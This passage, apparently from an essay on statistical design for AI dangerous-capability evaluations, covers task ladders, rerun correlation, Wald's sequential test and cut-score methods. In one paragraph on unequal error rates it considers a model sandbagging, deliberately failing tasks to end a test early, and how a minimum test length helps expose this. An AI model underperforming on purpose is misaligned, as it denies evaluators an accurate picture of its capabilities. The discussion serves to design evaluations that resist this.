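Halving the width of every tier doubles the number of tasks per tier and quadruples the total. If each task takes an expert weeks to build, an evaluator could perhaps build enough for the second row of this table, but hardly enough for the third.

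Even the second row sets a modest standard, because most models are not in the middle of a tier. If models' abilities are spread evenly across the tiers and the evaluator assigns each model to the tier that contains its estimate, about 20% of models end up in the wrong tier with the 40-task ladder and 28% with the 20-task ladder. Most of these mistakes involve models close to a border, where being one tier off may matter little, but half of all mistakes place a model too low. Adding tasks reduces the error rate slowly, and cutting it from 20% to 10% would take 160 tasks.

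### What reruns are worth

Running the same tasks again costs much less than building new ones. To see how much it helps, suppose one run of a task has variance v and any two runs of it have a correlation of ρ. The average of k runs then has variance

v × (1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k

The average of m independent runs has variance v/m. Setting this equal to the variance of the average of k correlated runs gives m = k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ), the effective-runs formula used earlier for METR's tasks. As k grows, m approaches but never exceeds 1/ρ. For a whole test, n tasks with k runs each count as nk/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent results. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) uses this form for an experiment on AI code editing.

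| Correlation between runs | Value of 2 runs | Value of 5 runs | Value of 20 runs | Limit | Standard error, 20 tasks run 5 times each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 5 | 0.43 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2 | 0.55 |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 | 0.65 |

For the half-size ladder to match the full one, repeated runs would have to make each task as informative as two tasks run once. If the correlation between runs of the same task is 0.2, three runs per task are enough. At 0.5, adding runs approaches that target but never reaches it, and at 0.8 the standard error would still be 0.64 with unlimited runs. Nguyen and Fithian found that repeated runs on METR's tasks agreed far more often than independent runs would, so an evaluator of long agent tasks shouldn't rely on the first row.

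Part of the correlation may come from how the evaluator launches the runs. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, points out that runs started in one batch share infrastructure, and that a model whose choices are nearly deterministic will repeat itself. Spreading reruns over several batches would reduce the correlation caused by a shared server fault, but not the correlation caused by the model lacking knowledge that the task requires.

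*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) reaches the same conclusion for a fixed number of runs. In its example, the variance between tasks is five times the variance between repeated runs of the same task. Splitting 400 runs across 100 tasks, with four runs each, then gives a standard error 68% lower than splitting them across ten tasks, with 40 runs each. This comparison includes the cost of running tasks but not of building them. If each task took an expert a month to build, the 90 extra tasks would require 90 more months of expert work.

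Their measured correlations on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, range from 0.30 to 0.77. These values can't be used directly for ρ in the ladder because they include agreement between repeated runs that comes from some questions being harder than others, and the ladder already accounts for difficulty.

Marking the same answer repeatedly has the same limit as running the same task repeatedly. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of the same item by one AI model gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings. An evaluator who uses an AI judge for open-ended tasks will therefore gain little by having it mark each answer ten times.

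Reruns are useful when the tier concerns reliability. Zhao cites a fit to METR's results in which the task length at which four runs all succeed half the time is about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. If the runs were independent and each doubling of human time lowered the log odds by 0.6, that length would be nearly seven times shorter. An evaluator could not have measured this difference with one run per task.

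### Wald's sequential test

So far the evaluator has been estimating ability, but for a tier decision she only needs to know which side of a cut score the model is on. The statistician Abraham Wald developed a test for such decisions in the 1940s, originally for factory quality control. *The Sequential Probability Ratio Test in Educational Testing* (Eggen, 2008) explains how examiners apply it to adaptive tests.

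The evaluator first chooses two abilities, one on each side of the cut score. Here they are 1 logit below and 1 logit above it. Between them lies the indifference zone, where she accepts that the test may decide either way. She also chooses two error rates: α, the chance of placing a model in the tier when its ability is at the lower point, and β, the chance of leaving it out when its ability is at the upper point. After every task, she calculates

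ratio = probability of the results at the upper point / probability of the results at the lower point

and follows three rules:

1. If the ratio is at least (1 − β)/α, stop and place the model in the tier.
2. If the ratio is at most β/(1 − α), stop and place the model below the tier.
3. Otherwise, run another task.

With both error rates at 5%, the upper limit is 0.95/0.05 = 19 and the lower limit is 1/19. A model at the upper point passes 73% of tasks whose difficulty equals the cut score, and a model at the lower point passes 27%. Each pass therefore multiplies the ratio by 73/27, or about 2.7, and each failure divides it by the same amount. A lead of two passes gives a ratio of only 7.4, but a lead of three gives 20.1, which exceeds the upper limit. The test therefore stops when the numbers of passes and failures differ by three.

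| Distance of the model's ability from the cut score (logits) | Average number of tasks | Chance of a decision for the wrong side |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0 | Neither side is wrong |
| 0.5 | 7.8 | 18% |
| 1 | 5.9 | 4.7% |
| 2 | 3.9 | 0.2% |

A fixed test decided by a majority of its results needs 11 tasks to reach a similar error rate (4.8%) at 1 logit from the cut. The sequential test needs about half as many on average.

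The evaluator can get much of this reduction in tasks without Wald's method by stopping the fixed test at six passes or six failures, since either is a majority of the 11 tasks. She makes the same decisions as she would with all 11, but runs an average of 8.1 tasks for a model 1 logit from the cut score and 9.3 for a model at the cut score. She never needs more than 11 tasks, whereas Wald's test has no maximum, and a model at the cut score has a 24% chance of needing more than 11.

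An evaluator has to build enough tasks for the longest test, not the average one. The ladder has only eight tasks at each border, and after all eight, Wald's test would still be undecided 21% of the time for a model 1 logit from the cut and 42% of the time for a model at the cut. Using the 11-task version at all five borders would require 55 tasks.

When the tasks at a border run out, the evaluator can continue with tasks from neighbouring tiers, but their results change the ratio by different amounts. The model enters the tier when the logarithm of the ratio reaches 2.94. A pass on a task at the cut adds 1 to the logarithm, and a failure subtracts 1. On a task 2 logits harder, a pass adds 1.74 and a failure subtracts only 0.26, because the model was likely to fail it anyway. On a task 2 logits easier, a pass adds 0.26 and a failure subtracts 1.74. Two straight passes on the harder tasks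 would place a model in the tier.

Reruns are risky in a test this short. If the evaluator ran one task three times and the model passed each time, a lead of three would end the test, even though the model might have passed only by using a trick specific to that task. Underestimating the difficulty of every border task by half a logit is also risky, because it raises the chance of missing a model 1 logit above the cut from 4.7% to 18%.

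### Evidence from simulated examinees

Educational researchers have tested these rules by simulation, with larger item banks than any AI evaluator has. Eggen used a bank of 250 mathematics items, 5,000 simulated test-takers and a maximum of 25 items per test. With 5% error rates, widening the indifference zone from about 0.3 to 0.5 and then 0.65 logits on each side cut the average test from 23.2 to 15.4 and then 11.4 items. The share of correct decisions fell only from 95.8% to 95.2%. A test that stopped when the confidence interval no longer contained the cut score used an average of 15.4 items and gave the correct decision 94.6% of the time.

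Thompson (2011), in *Termination Criteria for Computerized Classification Testing*, simulated 10,000 test-takers answering four-option multiple-choice questions. Wald's test was correct in 95.7% of decisions with an average of 39 questions, slightly better than a fixed test of 100. Stopping by confidence interval took 52 to 55 questions to reach the same accuracy. These tests are much longer than those in the ladder because guessing and low discrimination make each answer less informative, and because Thompson used a much narrower indifference zone. He found that accuracy began to fall once the zone extended more than 0.3 units on each side of the cut. The ladder's zone of 1 logit therefore sacrifices some accuracy to keep the number of tasks small.

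The choice of stopping rule also affects which tasks to run. Thompson notes that confidence intervals work better with items matched to the current ability estimate, while Wald's test works better with items that are most informative at the cut score. An evaluator who cares mainly about one cut score can therefore concentrate her task-building budget on items near it, but she will learn less about models far from it.

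Finkelman's stochastic curtailment, which Eggen describes, can shorten the test further by stopping it when more items could still change the decision but probably won't. In one example with a single cut score, it used 20% fewer items with the same accuracy. In a separate article, *Computerized classification testing with the Rasch model*, Eggen calls both Wald's test with a maximum length and the curtailed version simple to apply.

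AISI has released optstop, a program that uses a different stopping rule for AI evaluations (Pilditch, 2026, *Knowing When to Stop*). It stops sampling when the estimated success rate is precise enough, whatever that rate is. In nine trials with about 200 items and ten runs of each, it would have cut 57–97% of the planned runs and changed the score by an average of 0.6 percentage points. Many of those runs were repeats, so the reduction would be smaller in a test that runs each task once.

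The program needs no calibrated item bank, which helps with new tasks. But the target in the trials was an interval less than 5 percentage points wide, which would take about 1,900 independent results at a pass rate near 50%. A ladder of 40 tasks would leave the interval much wider. For such cases, the program has a second rule that ends testing when the interval has almost stopped narrowing, but the interval may still contain the cut score at that point.

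Pilditch includes a safeguard that evaluators of dangerous capabilities should copy. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, the program treats the interval as five times wider than it is, so it samples for longer. A run of failures makes the estimate look precise, but a rare success may just not have happened yet.

### When one mistake is worse than the other

Setting equal error rates treats a false alarm as being as bad as a missed danger. *Classification and Measurement* (Linacre, 1996) gives examples from professional exams where one error is clearly worse than the other. For brain surgeons, an examiner might want to be 99% sure of failing those who should fail but only 90% sure of passing those who should pass. For teachers renewing a certificate, the examiner might want to be 95% sure of passing those who should pass and accept a 50% chance of passing those who should fail.

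A tier decision is closer to the surgeon's exam, except that the dangerous mistake is to miss a model that has reached the tier. Suppose the evaluator allows a 1% chance of missing a model 1 logit above the cut and a 20% chance of a false alarm for a model 1 logit below it. The limits on the ratio become 0.99/0.20 = 4.95 and 0.01/0.80 = 0.0125. She now places a model in the tier when passes outnumber failures by two, and below it only when failures outnumber passes by five.

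| | Equal error rates (5% and 5%) | Unequal error rates (1% missed, 20% false alarms) |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, 1 logit above the cut | 4.7% | 0.6% |
| False alarm, 1 logit below the cut | 4.7% | 13% |
| Placed in the tier, exactly at the cut | 50% | 71% |
| Average tasks, 1 logit above | 5.9 | 4.2 |
| Average tasks, at the cut | 9.0 | 10.0 |
| Average tasks, 1 logit below | 5.9 | 8.8 |

The actual error rates are below the chosen ones because the lead can only change by whole tasks. Most of the extra testing falls on weaker models, which now need more evidence to be cleared. This seems reasonable, since a false alarm can lead to a fuller test before anyone imposes burdensome safeguards. OpenAI follows the same logic when it treats a model as High because it cannot rule that level out, but it does not state an error rate.

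The unequal rule also gives some protection against deliberate failure. Under the equal rule, a model can end the test by failing three tasks in a row, while the unequal rule requires five. Neither rule would stop a determined sandbagger, but a minimum test length would leave room for the easy tasks that can expose one. Thompson used a minimum of 20 questions, but did so because candidates complain if they fail after only a few.

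### Five borders and tests in stages

The ladder has five borders. Eggen describes how to handle two by running a separate sequential test for each on the same answers. Under the Rasch formula, the two tests cannot contradict each other by placing someone above the higher border but below the lower one. In his simulation with three categories, the method took an average of 16.8 items and gave about 90% correct decisions when each new item was chosen for the border nearest the test-taker. Choosing items to separate the two borders in general took 18 to 19 items and was slightly less accurate.

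Waiting for each result before choosing the next task can be slow. If a task takes eight hours to run and mark, nine tasks in sequence take three days, while all 40 could run in parallel in eight hours. A multistage test is a compromise in which the evaluator chooses tasks in groups instead of one at a time.

On the ladder, she could start with two tasks from each tier, ten in all. For a model in the middle of tier 3, this gives a standard error of 1.0. In the second stage, she would run the six remaining tasks at each of the two borders nearest the estimate. If these are the right borders, at 0 and 2, the final standard error is 0.55 after 22 tasks, compared with 0.50 after all 40. The test takes 16 hours.

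About a third of the time, the first estimate would be off by more than 1 logit, and the evaluator would test the model at the wrong pair of borders. Even if the second stage used the tasks at 2 and 4, the estimate would still count all 22 results and have a standard error of 0.64. The evaluator could then add a third stage with the tasks at 0.

Multistage tests also suit expert-built tasks because evaluators can check each group of tasks in advance for overlapping skills, shared code or an unbalanced mix of attacks. This is hard when a program picks tasks one by one. If the groups are small and a task leaks, evaluators know which part of the test it affects and can replace it without redesigning the rest.

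### Setting the cut score

In the ladder, a model reaches a tier when it would pass half the tier's tasks, but this rule is only a convention. A written definition, such as the ability to automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, doesn't specify a threshold in logits, so someone has to judge what performance it implies. Examination boards have the same problem with words like "competent", and they usually ask a panel of experts to decide.

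In the Angoff method, which William Angoff described in 1971, each expert imagines a candidate who only just meets the definition and estimates the chance that this candidate would pass each item. The sum of these chances is the candidate's expected score, and the average across the panel becomes the cut score.

Suppose a panel considers the 24 tasks in tiers 2, 3 and 4. On average, the experts think a model just dangerous enough for tier 3 would pass 90% of tier 2 tasks, 60% of tier 3 tasks and 20% of tier 4 tasks. The expected score is 8 × (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.2) = 13.6 out of 24. To use this score in an adaptive test, the evaluator needs to convert it to the ability that gives the same expected score, a conversion Thompson also describes. Under the Rasch formula, that ability is 0.44 logits, so the panel's border for tier 3 is almost half a logit above the one the simple rule gives.

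Disagreement among experts adds to the uncertainty. If individual experts' cut scores have a standard deviation of 0.8 logits, the average of six experts has a standard error of 0.33. Combined with the test's standard error of 0.50, this gives a standard error of 0.60 for the distance between model and border. To get back to 0.50 by testing alone, the evaluator would need nearly seven tasks per logit instead of four, or about 70 tasks over 10 logits. A larger panel would be cheaper, and with 24 experts the combined standard error would be 0.53.

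The bookmark method, which American test developers introduced in the 1990s, uses items that models or people have already answered. The organisers give the experts a booklet of these items, sorted from easiest to hardest. Each expert places a bookmark after the last item that a borderline candidate would probably pass, where "probably" usually means a two-thirds chance. Odds of 2 to 1 correspond to ln 2 = 0.69 logits, so a bookmark after an item of difficulty 2 gives a cut score of 2.69. With an even chance, the cut score would be 2. If tiers are 2 logits wide, the choice between these two probabilities moves the border by about a third of a tier.

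The ladder is badly designed for bookmarks because its tasks come in five clumps. An expert who thinks the border lies between two clumps has nowhere to put the bookmark. If the evaluator spaced the 40 tasks a quarter of a logit apart, the standard error would be about the same and she could place the border much more precisely. But fewer tasks would lie exactly at any one border, so Wald's test would need slightly more tasks.

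The Angoff method is harder for experts to apply to AI models than to people. A security specialist who has trained many apprentices can picture a borderline one, but nobody has long experience with borderline tier 3 models. Such a model may solve a cryptography problem that defeats most professionals and then lose track of a password. Tasks that are hard for people aren't always hard for models, so the experts' estimated pass rates could be far off. The bookmark method avoids part of this problem because it ranks tasks by difficulty using models' actual results.

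The bookmark method can't set a border that no model has approached, however, because unsolved tasks have no reliable place in the booklet. An evaluator could instead use the Angoff method to set a provisional border for the next tier, then ask the panel to place bookmarks once models begin to solve some of the tasks. If the second border is lower than the first, some models already tested may belong in the higher tier.
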